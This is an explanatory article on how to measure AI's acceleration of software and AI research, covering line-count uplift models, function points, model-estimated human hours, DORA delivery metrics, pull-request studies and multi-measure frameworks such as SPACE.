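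Kwa also built a version of the model that separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code. It assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code, and that neither kind can easily replace the other. Suppose that each took half of all coding time before AI. To produce eight times as many lines overall, low-stakes coding must become 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster. People then shift time towards high-stakes code, and end up with 11.8 times as much low-stakes code and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code. In the model, this mixture is worth 6.2 times the original code, and the square root of 6.2 gives an uplift of 2.49.

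Kwa calculates an uplift of 2.33 when low-stakes code takes 90 per cent of coding time, rising to 2.66 when it takes 30 per cent. The formula uses one number for both that share and the weight of low-stakes code in the total, but the two are equal only at 50 per cent. Making them consistent changes the range to 2.40–2.76, which doesn't affect the conclusion. Combining the model with a verbosity factor of 1.83 has a larger effect, lowering Kwa's original range to 1.84–2.08.

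Some of the new code may be valuable to Anthropic without helping research. One reader argued that most of it is probably for products like Claude Code, which win customers but don't directly improve the next model. Anthropic's figure covers everyone who contributes code, so it doesn't separate product code from research code. Another reader, who builds products with agents, said they test many more ideas than before but find good ones about as often, because coming up with ideas is now the bottleneck.

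### Did people use their time well?

Kwa's calculation depends on treating how researchers spend their time as evidence of what is useful. It assumes that if people merge eight times as much code, the code was worth the time it took. Kwa admits that this is doubtful, since people may write code because directing an agent is fun or because company policy encourages it. They can also be wrong about what saves time, as in METR's 2025 trial, where developers felt faster with AI but were slower. One commenter added that merged code is easy to notice and praise, so engineers may gradually produce more of it even though Anthropic doesn't reward line counts.

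The eightfold figure fits two explanations, which the same commenter described. Kwa assumes that people wouldn't waste their time on that scale, and concludes that code must be a fairly good substitute for other work. A sceptic who is confident that code isn't such a good substitute can conclude instead that people must be wasting some of their time.

Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree with Kwa, thinks a twofold uplift is plausible but that Kwa updated too far on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and that perhaps half of it has very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, and an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa replies that an uplift below 2 would need very large effects, along with little help from AI on other work. For coding alone, the effects don't need to be very large, because Rush's two discounts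 are each smaller than ones Kwa considers plausible and together they bring the uplift below 2. But Anthropic's staff poll suggests that AI does help with other work, though the poll relies on people's own estimates.

Later evidence that doesn't use line counts points to a larger uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and infers from a doubled rate of progress that researchers are perhaps four to nine times faster, or even ten. This estimate depends on how much of the progress comes from labour and how much from compute.

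Anthropic could settle much of the argument about its figure with data it already has or could easily collect. If its researchers now spend about half their time coding, as they may have done before, that would suggest an elasticity near 1. If they spend a fifth, extra code is a poor substitute for other work. Running the deletion test on old and new code would give Anthropic its own verbosity factor, to replace the one from ten developers using early-2025 models. Counting research code separately from product code would show how much of the eightfold rise is in research.

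## Can output be counted by what it does rather than by its length?

Anthropic would not need a verbosity factor if it could measure what its code does instead of how long it is. Software engineers call such a measure functional size, and its best-known unit, the function point, dates from 1979. Researchers have recently tried something similar by showing a language model a finished piece of work and asking how many hours a skilled person would have needed to produce it without AI.

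### Counting functions

Allan Albrecht of IBM wanted a measure of size that would not change with the programming language, so he measured a program by the data it takes in, puts out and keeps. His 1979 paper, as quoted in Bugayenko's lecture slides *Function Points*, counted four kinds of component and allowed an adjustment of up to 25 per cent either way for difficulty. In 1984 IBM added complexity ratings for individual components and a set of system characteristics, according to InformIT's *Function Points*.

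The version that became standard has five kinds of component. Finnie, Wittig and Desharnais (1997), in *Reassessing Function Points*, list the points for each:

| Component | Example | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External input | A form for entering an order | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| External output | A monthly sales report | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| External inquiry | Looking up an order's status | 3 | 4 | 6 |
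| Internal file | Customer records the program maintains | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| External file | Price lists another program maintains | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The person counting rates each component as low, average or high, depending on how many data items and files it involves. Suppose an ordering program has 10 inputs, 5 outputs, 4 inquiries, 3 internal files and 2 external files, all of average complexity. Its size is

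(10 × 4) + (5 × 5) + (4 × 4) + (3 × 10) + (2 × 7) = 125 function points.

If every component were low, the total would be 93, and if every one were high, it would be 184.

The counter then rates 14 characteristics of the whole system, such as its transaction rate and how easy it is to install, from 0 to 5. If the ratings add up to *S*, the counter multiplies the point total by 0.65 + 0.01*S*. The multiplier ranges from 0.65 to 1.35, so the ordering program could score from 81 to 169 points.

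Function points solve the problem that made better programming languages look worse. If the program that took 15 months to build in assembly and 7 months in a high-level language has 125 function points, the assembly team produces 8.3 points a month and the high-level-language team produces 17.9. If an AI assistant writes the same program in twice as many lines, the program still has 125 function points.

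### Would two people get the same count?

A script can count lines, but a function point count depends on someone's judgement about what each component is and how complex it is. *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* (Connolley, 1990), an MIT thesis supervised by Chris Kemerer, tested how much people's judgements differ. Kemerer later published *Reliability of Function Points Measurement, A Field Experiment* (1993) on the same question.

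At each of the 25 participating sites, a coordinator chose one or two of the organisation's own programs and asked up to four people to count them independently, two using the standard rules and two using a newer variant. Connolley received a pair of counts under the standard rules for 29 programs. The correlation between the paired counts was 0.93, and each count was on average 10.5 per cent away from the mean of its pair, so the two counts were about 21 per cent apart. For the 125-point program, one person might get 112 and the other 138.

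People disagreed much more about the parts than about the total. The average error was 48 per cent for external files and 35 per cent for inquiries. Many of these differences cancel out in the total, because something that one person calls an inquiry and another calls an output adds a similar number of points either way.

An earlier experiment, recounted by Connolley, found worse agreement. Graham Low and Ross Jeffery gave 22 experienced counters the specifications of two small programs, and the standard deviation of the counts was 46 per cent of the mean for one program and 34 per cent for the other. The counters may not have followed the same rules, though, and one organisation's counts were especially erratic. Low and Jeffery still recommended function points over line counts for estimating the size of a system in advance.

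How much the disagreement matters depends on the size of the effect a company is looking for. If one person counts last year's program and another counts this year's, a team that hasn't improved at all can look 23 per cent more productive. A company hoping to detect a 10 per cent gain from a new tool would therefore have to average over many projects, but a several-fold increase in output would show up despite an error of 20 per cent.

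Counting time is a more practical obstacle. Connolley's participants needed 4.6 hours on average, for programs that averaged 582 points. Jones says in *Read About the Universal Software Metric* that manual counting is too slow and costly above 10,000 points, although he was promoting an automatic method for which he had applied for a patent. At the pace of Connolley's participants, 10,000 points would take about two working weeks, which is not much for a project of that size. Counting every change as it arrives would be far more work. Epoch AI found 7,524 changes merged into the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the 14 months to mid-June 2026. Even at half an hour each, the shortest time in Connolley's study, counting them would take one person nearly two years.

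### What the points leave out

People can agree on a count that is still a poor measure of size. Albrecht set the weights by "trial and debate", so no theory explains why an average internal file should be worth two average outputs. Finnie and colleagues tested the weights on 299 projects from 17 organisations. If the weights were right, a project's mix of components would not affect its points per hour. But projects with a high proportion of inquiries produced far fewer points per hour, which suggests that inquiries deserve more points than they get.

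The 14-part adjustment also did badly. It was supposed to even out productivity differences between easy and difficult systems, but it made them larger for online data entry and data communications. In *The Adequacy of the Fourteen General Systems Characteristics*, Prater and Willoughby (1999) surveyed function point users and found that a strong contingent wanted to abolish the 14 characteristics.

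Charles Symons objected to the weights in *Function point analysis* (1988) and proposed an alternative called Mark II. In the standard method, the most complex input earns 6 points and the simplest earns 3, so a huge order form can't be worth more than two tiny ones. Mark II adds up the individual data items that go in and out and the kinds of stored record that the program uses, so a component's size has no upper limit. Symons based Mark II's weights on how much effort each part took to develop (Wittig, Finnie and Morris, 1998).

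Symons (2006) later described a large global bank that had invested heavily in improving its software development. Its projects' delivery rate, measured in standard function points, barely improved. If the bank's transactions were large and complex, the ceiling on points per transaction could have hidden a real gain. But the rate would also have stayed flat if the investment had failed, and Symons had helped create a competing method, COSMIC.

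COSMIC, which an international group developed in the late 1990s, replaces the table of weights with a single rule. A program gets one point each time a group of data enters it, leaves it, or moves to or from storage. When a customer places an order, for example, the program might receive the order, read the customer's record, read the stock level, store the order and send a confirmation, for 5 points. A larger transaction gets more points. People still have to decide what counts as a group of data, and *Reliability of COSMIC functional size measurement results* found that accuracy depends on the knowledge and care of the person measuring.

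Neither method accounts well for the difficulty of algorithms. Suppose two programs take a list of addresses and return a delivery route. One visits the addresses in the order they arrived, and the other finds a route close to the shortest possible. Both programs have the same kinds of input and output, so they are counted as the same size. Albrecht's 14 characteristics include complex processing, but even the highest rating for it adds only 0.05 to the multiplier. Connolley describes function points as suited to management information systems rather than computation-intensive software.

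Defenders writing in CrossTalk (2001), a journal of defence software engineering, reply that an analyst can break an algorithm into functional components and count those. This is a reasonable answer for a payroll program, which is difficult because it has hundreds of separate tax rules. It doesn't help with the delivery route, because a good routing algorithm may have no more components than a bad one.

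### Estimating hours instead

Symons based the weights on effort, which made functional size partly a measure of how long people take to build something. Language models can estimate that time directly by reading the code, so they can assign more hours to a clever routing algorithm than to a simple one, and they can do this for thousands of changes. The Anthropic engineer who thought Claude's 800 fixes would have taken a person four years was making the same kind of estimate.

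Epoch AI used this method on the Codex repository. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read a description of each merged change and a sample of its code. Each model estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to produce exactly that change alone and without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate for each change and totaled the hours per day for each of 41 core contributors. If a contributor's total for one day is more than 24 hours, one person could not have done that day's work without AI.

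The share of working days with at least 24 estimated hours rose from 1.0 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 8.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. The share with at least 12 hours rose from 7.3 to 25.1 per cent over the same period. Epoch's summary compares the latest 24-hour figure with 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, but that was only about two days out of 101.

Some of these days may be an artefact of when engineers commit their work, because Epoch divides a change's hours among the days on which its author made commits. An engineer who works on something for three days but commits it only on the third will seem to have done it all in one day. This can't explain the increase unless contributors also began to commit less often or in larger batches.

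To estimate how much time seven staff members saved, METR also needed to estimate how much time they spent. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which a person typed something to Claude Code. Someone who spends half an hour silently reading an agent's code adds nothing to this total, which would make the savings look larger than they were. METR counted each window once even if the person was directing several agents. The staff member with the largest savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

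### Agreement and calibration

The estimates from Epoch's three models are closely aligned on which changes are large and which are small, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but they differ more on the number of hours. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Connolley's human counters differed by only about a fifth, but they were counting components under written rules, which is easier than estimating how long something would have taken.

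A measure can track differences in effort between projects and still be badly wrong about how much effort each one took. Connolley reports that in 1987 Kemerer compared methods of predicting effort on 15 finished projects. SLIM, a model based on lines of code, explained 88 per cent of the variation in effort, against 55 per cent for function points. SLIM's predictions were off by 772 per cent on average, however, and those based on function points by 103 per cent. SLIM needed recalibrating before anyone could use its predictions as estimates of months of work.

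Calibration matters for Epoch's result because 24 hours is an absolute threshold. If the work takes twice as long as the models estimate, every day estimated at 12 hours or more counts towards the share, and the latest share is 25 per cent instead of 8. If it takes half as long, the share is less than 8 per cent. The upward trend in the share is more reliable than its level, as long as the models' bias stays the same.

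The bias could grow, however, if agents' code is getting longer. Epoch tells its models that line count is a weak signal, but it also asks them how long a person would need to write exactly the code that was merged. Padded code takes longer to write by hand, so padding still inflates the estimate to some extent. METR asks how long equivalent output would take to produce, which allows its model to ignore padding. Even so, the number of lines that one METR staff member committed each day explained about 46 per cent of the variation in the estimated time. Part of that relationship is legitimate, since bigger jobs usually need more code.

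METR checked its model against 34 estimates by its own staff. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were higher. This may be partly because staff specialise and would have finished their own tasks faster than the experienced engineer whose time the model estimates. METR also asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them over a few days, and every answer was below the figure METR had calculated for that person. But nobody timed an engineer doing these tasks without AI, so METR could only compare one set of estimates with another. Epoch says the check doesn't carry over directly to its own study, because its models are given code changes rather than transcripts of people working with agents.

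Having the models read more carefully doesn't seem to change their estimates much. When Epoch let them reason for longer on a random sample of 20 changes, the median estimate shifted by about 10 per cent. Giving them the full code and tools for reading other files made almost no further difference. To find out which model's estimates are on the right scale, Epoch would need records of how long comparable work took before engineers had AI.

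### Work nobody would have paid for

Function points count only the features users asked for. In 1979, a company had to pay people for months to build those features, so managers had a reason to reject any that weren't worth the cost. Companies still paid for many features that hardly anyone used. Because AI makes optional work cheap, managers now have less reason to reject it.

A human-time estimate can overstate the value of work that would not have been done without AI, because it counts all the time the work would have taken by hand. In METR's study, one staff member looked back at eight merged changes and judged that about three and a half of them would not have happened without AI. Those changes made up about 47 per cent of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

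Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours with an agent on work that a model estimates would take 40 hours by hand, and 47 per cent of those 40 hours belong to tasks the researcher would otherwise have skipped. Measured by time saved, the gain is fourfold. If the extra tasks were worthless, the researcher produced about 21 hours' worth of wanted work, a gain of 2.1 times. If they were worth something, but less than the time they would have taken by hand, the true gain is between 2.1 and 4 times. Epoch calls its estimates an upper bound on time saved for the same reason.

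The gain over a whole week is usually smaller still, because the transcripts leave out other work. In METR's example, a researcher who saves time by a factor of four during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings saves time by a factor of only 2.5 overall. Using chatbots for other work could raise the overall figure, but METR doubts that it did for the people in its study.

### The size of an experiment

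Functional size measures machine learning research even less well than it measures algorithms, because the most important changes to a model often leave its functions unchanged. A chatbot and its far more capable successor can have the same number of function points, since both take in text and produce text. A researcher who finds a better setting for the training run may change one number in a file and add no functions.

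The filter for near-duplicate web pages shows the same problem on a smaller scale. It takes in a collection of pages and outputs a smaller one, so it would count for a few points whether or not it improved the model. If it made no difference, the researcher would probably delete it, and a week's work would then have a functional size of zero.

Estimates of human time can at least assign some hours to that week, but the existing methods would often miss it. Epoch counts only merged changes, and code for a failed idea may never be merged. METR tells its model to give zero minutes to work that the user rejects or abandons. This makes sense for ordinary programming, where a feature that doesn't work is useless, but an experiment can run perfectly and give a disappointing answer. METR's rules count the hours if the researcher thanks the agent and moves on to something unrelated, but the model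 might treat the same experiment as abandoned if the researcher drops the approach and asks the agent to try another.

Even a correct count of the hours would not measure how much people learned from an experiment. What they learned depends on what they believed beforehand and what they would have done without the result. A two-hour test that keeps a company from using a month's compute on a bad idea can be worth more than a two-week study that confirms what everyone expected. If ten agents each run the same failed test because none of them knows about the others, the estimated human time is ten times as large even though the company learns only one result.

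## Do delivery speed and stability show whether AI helps?

A company can also measure how quickly changes reach users and how often they break something, regardless of how much work each change took. The best-known measures come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google. DevOps is the practice of having the people who write software also help to run it. These measures count an agent's code only after a team releases it to users, and if the code then fails, they count the failure too.

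### One team's month

A deployment puts a new version of a program into production, where people use it. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines five measures based on deployments. The table applies them to an invented team that runs the checkout page of an online shop and starts using coding agents on July 1.

| Measure | Definition | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | Deployments in a given period | 20 | 30 |
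| Lead time for changes | Time from committing a change to deploying it | 30 hours | 24 hours |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that need immediate intervention | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned fixes for problems in production | 3 of 20 (15%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

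DORA groups the first three as throughput and the last two as instability. All three throughput measures improved in July, including deployment frequency, which rose 50 per cent. But nine of July's deployments were unplanned fixes, so planned deployments rose only from 17 to 21, or 24 per cent. The total time customers were affected by failures also doubled, from six hours in June (two failures averaging three hours each) to twelve in July (six failures of two hours each).

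Lead time starts when a programmer commits a change, so it leaves out the time spent writing the code, where AI helps most. Faster coding can even lengthen lead time. Suppose agents raise the number of changes ready for review from 20 a week to 30, but reviewers can handle only 25. The team deploys more than before, but the queue grows by five changes every week. After ten weeks, 50 changes are waiting, and a new one waits two weeks for review.

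### What the evidence consists of

According to the measurement company DX, DORA grew out of an annual survey by the software company Puppet, which approached the writer Gene Kim in 2012 about working together. Kim then worked on the research with Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble. In 2018 the three published the book *Accelerate*, which made the measures widely known, and Google acquired DORA.

DORA has changed its measures over time. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that DORA's first study, in 2014, found that change failure rate correlated too weakly with the other measures to form a single scale with them. In 2023 DORA narrowed recovery time to failures caused by a software change, which excluded events such as a power cut at a data centre. It added the rework rate in 2024. The CD Foundation (2025), an industry group for software delivery, says teams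 that track the four older measures needn't rush to add it, because their change failure rate may already capture much of the same information.

Most of DORA's data comes from survey questions that ask for approximate values. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted in June and July 2025. The most common answer for lead time was between one day and one week, and the most common for change failure rate was between 8 and 16 per cent. These bands are so wide that a team that cut its lead time from six days to two would give the same answer both times, as would a team whose failure rate rose from 9 per cent to 15.

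The findings are also correlations. DORA has long argued that teams don't have to choose between speed and stability, and in the 2025 survey the two groups of teams that did well at both together made up 40 per cent of respondents. This shows that good teams can have both, but not what happens to a given team when it speeds up. The checkout team could belong to either of DORA's best groups in June and still do badly in July.

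### What DORA found about AI

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 per cent fall in throughput and a 7.2 per cent rise in instability. These effects are small. If they applied directly to the checkout team's June figures, deployments would fall from 20 to 19.7, and the failure rate would rise from 10 to 10.7 per cent. Google asked teams to treat these findings as hypotheses to test for themselves.

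In 2025, people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput than similar people who had adopted it less, reversing the 2024 result, but they still reported more instability. None of the effects is larger than about 0.2 on the standardised scale DORA uses, and they can't be compared directly with the 2024 percentages. Of the ten outcomes, instability has the second-largest association with AI adoption, and throughput the seventh.

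DORA suggests that people, organisations and tools had had a year to adapt. Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved before instability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey can't test either. DORA also designed its measure of AI adoption for the 2025 survey, so the change in measurement could explain part of the reversal.

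That measure combines people's answers about how much they rely on AI, how much they trust its output, and how often they turn to it to solve problems. People whose AI-assisted work goes well will probably trust AI more and so count as heavier adopters, which means some of the association between adoption and good outcomes could come from good outcomes raising measured adoption. The instability result is harder to explain this way, since people whose deployments keep failing would presumably trust AI less.

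DORA found no sign that instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. This was a test of some engineers' argument that more failures are acceptable if a team can fix them quickly.

The 2025 results mostly describe an earlier kind of AI use, since 61 per cent of respondents said they never used AI as an agent working in the background. DORA announced in September 2026 that it would not run a survey this year, so it won't have newer survey results to replace them. In *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, Circei (2026) calls the decision defensible because an annual survey is too slow for a field that changes every quarter, but regrets the loss of a benchmark from an organisation with no measurement product to sell. Circei, who runs a company that sells one, advises readers to discount its claims accordingly.

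DORA published a report in 2026 on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes a dip in productivity for the first one to three months, followed by a rise. A company that measured its teams a month after they adopted AI might therefore conclude that AI had slowed them down.

*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post on the same report, reports that the change failure rate in the report's model rises from 5 to 6 per cent after a company adopts AI. The post also gives rises of 242 per cent in incidents per pull request (a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code) and nearly 60 per cent in monthly incidents. These last two figures can't both describe the same pool of changes. If incidents rose by a factor of 1.6 while incidents per pull request rose by a factor of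 3.42, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but the post describes throughput as rising. The figures may come from different samples or different ways of averaging. The rise from 5 to 6 per cent is more modest, and it wouldn't show up in DORA's own survey band of 4 to 8 per cent, which contains both values.

### Pull requests at 400 companies

Companies can count merged pull requests automatically, which avoids the problems of surveys. In *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, a preliminary analysis from March 2026, DX drew a random sample from 400 companies and followed it from November 2024 to February 2026. AI usage rose by 65 per cent on average, while merged pull requests rose by 9.97 per cent. DX left out teams that set pull-request targets for individual engineers, because those engineers had a reason to inflate the count.

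Developers at several of the companies told DX that writing code had never been the bottleneck. Amdahl's law supports this, since developers who code one day a week would have to code about 1.8 times as fast to get 10 per cent more done overall.

Many developers already used AI in November 2024, so DX's 10 per cent figure reflects the extra use since then, not the whole effect of AI. DX also has no comparison group, so the figure may include the effects of other changes at the companies over those 15 months. One reader pointed out that the analysis doesn't report the size of the pull requests, which the reader had seen growing. The count understates the gain only if each pull request now does more, rather than just being longer.

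The analysis may also have ended too early. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 companies and puts the share of code written by AI at 24 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, 34 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 52 per cent in the second. Most of that increase came after the pull-request data ended. DX sells a platform for measuring engineers' work, and its sample consists of companies that use the platform, which probably pay more attention to productivity than most. DX has an interest in persuading companies that they need to measure AI's effects, though a gain of 10 per cent does not flatter AI vendors.

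Another measurement vendor, Faros AI, found a much larger number. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* associates AI assistants with 21 per cent more completed tasks and 98 per cent more merged pull requests, but no change in organisations' delivery measures. The first two figures imply about 1.64 times as many merged pull requests per completed task. Measuring output by pull requests would therefore suggest that it had nearly doubled, when the number of completed tasks had risen by about a fifth.

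More recent counts from individual companies are larger still. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls, including testing and the ability to undo bad changes. *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026) quotes a statement that Anthropic merged around 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. Git, the standard system for storing and merging code, could not keep up, so the company had to replace it.

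A twelvefold rise in four months is far too large to come from hiring, so agents must now be merging changes on a scale that DX's February data does not reflect. But to judge whether Anthropic's software improved at a similar rate, we would need to know at least how large the changes were, how many failed and how many only repaired earlier ones.

### Splitting, ranking and blaming

DORA advises teams to make each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to review and undo. But this means that its measures also depend on how a team groups its changes into deployments. Suppose a team has five small improvements ready, one of which contains a bug. Deploying them together counts as one deployment with a failure rate of 100 per cent, while deploying them one at a time counts as five deployments with a failure rate of 20 per cent. The team looks five times as fast and five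 times as stable when it deploys them separately, but users get the same five improvements and the same bug either way.

Measuring stability as well as speed doesn't help here, because splitting improves both scores. A team can guard against this by also tracking the number of failures, which is one with or without splitting, and how long they affected users. Splitting may still be worthwhile because the bug will be easier to find, but that benefit is much smaller than the change in the scores.

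Ranking teams can also mislead, because they work on different systems. A team that maintains a bank's mainframe may deploy once a month because a mistake could stop people's salaries from arriving, while a mobile app team deploys every day. Harvey warns against comparing such different systems, combining several teams' figures into one, or making teams compete. DORA intends the measures for comparing a single application or service with its own past. A company-wide average can also change even if every existing team works as before. For example, starting ten web projects that deploy daily raises a company's average deployment frequency.

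The measures make even less sense for individuals. An engineer on the checkout team who makes the riskiest changes will cause more failed deployments than one who only edits the text on buttons, and an engineer who spends July reviewing the agents' code may deploy nothing. Harvey also warns against turning a measure into a goal, such as requiring every application to deploy several times a day by the end of the year. Instead of relying on a single measure, Harvey recommends using several with some tension between them, so that a team can't easily improve one by neglecting another.

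### Delivery measures for research

Harvey says the five measures also suit teams that build large language models. This is reasonable for the software that serves a model to users, because a company updates and repairs it like any other program. But most research is never deployed, so a research group would need equivalent measures based on experiments. No standard set exists, but some candidates are fairly obvious.

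| Software delivery | Possible research equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | Experiments finished per researcher | One experiment may consist of one run or a hundred |
| Lead time for changes | Time from a written plan to a result | Much of it may be waiting for compute |
| Recovery time | Time to restart a failed run or correct a wrong result | Nobody may notice the wrong result |
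| Change failure rate | Share of experiments that crash or contain an invalidating error | A disappointing result is not a failure |
| Rework rate | Share of experiments that only redo faulty ones | Deliberate replication is useful work |

The number of experiments, which OpenAI already tracks in some form, is as easy to inflate as the number of deployments, because a researcher who tries 50 settings for a training run can count them as one experiment or 50. Time from plan to result is harder to manipulate and probably more informative, especially if the group records waiting time separately. If AI cuts the coding for an experiment from twelve hours to two, but the experiment then waits four days for chips, faster coding won't help much, and the group needs more chips or fewer experiments.

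Measuring reliability alongside speed would be as useful in research as in software. Ana, the invented researcher, went from six experiments a month to nine with AI. Suppose ten researchers like her used to finish 60 experiments a month, of which 10 per cent were worthless because of an error. That left 54 sound results. With AI they finish 90, but they check the code less carefully and 30 per cent are worthless, which leaves 63. The group runs 50 per cent more experiments but gets only 17 per cent more sound results. Its true gain may be even smaller, because people will act on some of the 27 worthless results.

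The difficulty is finding out that 30 per cent are worthless. When a checkout page breaks, customers can't pay, and the team hears about it within minutes. When a researcher accidentally tests a model on text that was in its training data, the experiment finishes normally and reports a good score. The group will discover the error only if somebody looks for it, so a group that stops checking its work will appear to become more reliable. Deployment gives software teams a test they don't have to arrange, which is probably the most important thing research lacks.

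A research group could create such a test by repeating a random sample of its experiments. Running the same code again would reproduce the same bug, so a second person or an agent would have to write new code from the experiment's description. Repeating one experiment in ten would use roughly a tenth more compute, but estimating the error rate would be slow, and the group may be using a different generation of AI by the time it has even a rough estimate. If it repeats six experiments a month and the true error rate is 10 per cent, it will find no errors in about half of the months. After ten months it will have repeated 60, and if six are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent.

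Recovery time applies better to AI research, at least for large training runs. These resemble a service in production because many people depend on them, monitoring software detects when they stop, and every idle hour wastes time on expensive chips. Claude's quick fix for the mass crash at Anthropic would count directly as a shorter recovery time.

For a new idea, the closest equivalent to a deployment is the decision to include it in the training of the company's next large model. A group could measure how long ideas take to reach that point, how many reach it, and how many the company later removes because they didn't work at full scale. These figures would be closer to outcomes than a count of experiments, and they would be hard to inflate because each large test uses scarce compute. But the counts would be very small, so they would vary a lot by chance. If Ana's company tests ten ideas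 a month at full scale and each has a one-in-five chance of success, it will adopt two in an average month, but four or more in about one month in eight.

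## Should AI acceleration be reported as one number or several?

Adopted ideas are close to what a company wants from its researchers, but there are few of them to count. Merged lines of code are plentiful but measure research poorly. A company can track both, along with several other measures. Software researchers have recommended using several measures for years, but they have had more trouble explaining what a company should conclude when the measures disagree.

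### The SPACE framework

In 2021 Nicole Forsgren, who helped create DORA, published SPACE with Margaret-Anne Storey and other colleagues. SPACE is a framework for choosing measures of developer productivity, named for its five dimensions. The table pairs each dimension with a measure that Ana's research group might use.

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible measure for a research group |
|---|---|---|
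| Satisfaction and well-being | How people feel about their work | Share of researchers who report burnout |
| Performance | The results of the work | Ideas adopted into the next large model |
| Activity | Counts of work done or things produced | Merged lines, experiments finished |
| Communication and collaboration | How well people work together | Time until a colleague reviews a plan |
| Efficiency and flow | How smoothly the work proceeds | Time from a written plan to a result |

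Forsgren and colleagues advise companies to cover at least three dimensions and to include at least one measure based on asking people. They also recommend measuring at more than one level, from the individual to the team and the whole system, because a gain at one level can be a loss at another. If Ana stops answering her colleagues' questions, she will probably finish more experiments, but the group may finish fewer.

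*EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first two months of compulsory remote work at Microsoft, in early 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20 per cent, while 78 per cent of developers reported feeling burned out. Pull requests alone would have made those two months look like a great success.

The effects of AI are also uneven. Houck and colleagues report that, among developers who regularly use AI tools, 88 per cent say the tools increase the number of tasks they complete, 62 per cent say they increase job satisfaction, and 49 per cent say they help with collaboration. These figures show how many developers noticed an improvement, not how large it was. Most research covers only some of these kinds of effect. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025) sorted existing studies by SPACE dimension. According to *The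 Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), about 90 per cent of those 39 studies covered at least two dimensions, but only 15 per cent covered more than three.

### From categories to metrics

SPACE gives a company categories to consider, but doesn't specify what to measure in each or how to weight them. According to DX, Storey has said the metrics in the paper were only examples. Later frameworks are more specific.

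*DevEx* (Noda, Storey and colleagues, 2023) focuses on three things that get in developers' way: slow feedback, the mental effort a task demands, and interruptions to concentration. For each, it recommends pairing data from the company's systems with developers' opinions, because either can mislead. Code reviews may look fast in the logs but still annoy developers with constant interruptions. Developers may be content with a slow build process because they have never timed it. *DevEx* also adds a few overall measures, such as how easy developers find it to deliver software, because fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, cutting meetings gives people more time to concentrate but can make it harder to work together.

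Executives still asked Abi Noda, who runs DX, what exactly they should measure, and Noda had to answer that it depended. In 2024 DX therefore released the Core 4, which names one key metric for each of four dimensions:

- Speed: merged pull requests per engineer.
- Effectiveness: a Developer Experience Index, which combines answers to 14 survey questions.
- Quality: the share of deployed changes that fail.
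- Impact: the share of time that engineers spend on new capabilities.

The first of these is an activity measure, and DX says companies should balance it against metrics like the experience index, explain it carefully to staff, set no targets or rewards for it, and never apply it to individuals. AI agents complicate the measure because DX excludes bot-authored pull requests. An agent's work may count if it is submitted through an engineer's account but may not if it comes from the agent's own account, so a company could change its score by changing its account policy.

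The experience index is itself a single number made from several, and Noda has tried to translate it into time saved. DX compared scores with developers' own estimates of the time they lose to inefficiency, and found that one extra point corresponds to 13 minutes saved per developer per week. In *Developer Productivity Metrics*, a DX-sponsored interview with Noda, Beck doubted that most developers have ever seen a really effective working environment to compare theirs with. Beck also objected that the same score can be good or bad depending on whether a team is exploring something new or getting value from something established. This objection applies even more to research, where a group that finishes fewer experiments may have moved on to harder questions.

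### Why several measures help

The best argument for several measures is that they fail in different ways. An agent that writes padded code raises the number of merged lines but not the number of finished experiments. A researcher who splits one experiment into five raises the number of experiments, but the chip time per experiment falls to a fifth. In either case, someone who saw only the number that rose would think the group had become more productive.

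Several measures can also show where effort has moved. *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) found that effort saved in one SPACE dimension often reappears in another. For instance, when AI writes code faster, developers have more code to check.

Some benefits of AI don't appear in any measure of speed. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asked 331 developers at Microsoft what AI lets them do that they could not do before. Familiar work done faster accounted for 45 per cent, and work previously beyond their reach for 36.9 per cent. If an engineer can now build a statistical model without a statistician's help, no speedup can be calculated, because the engineer's old speed was zero.

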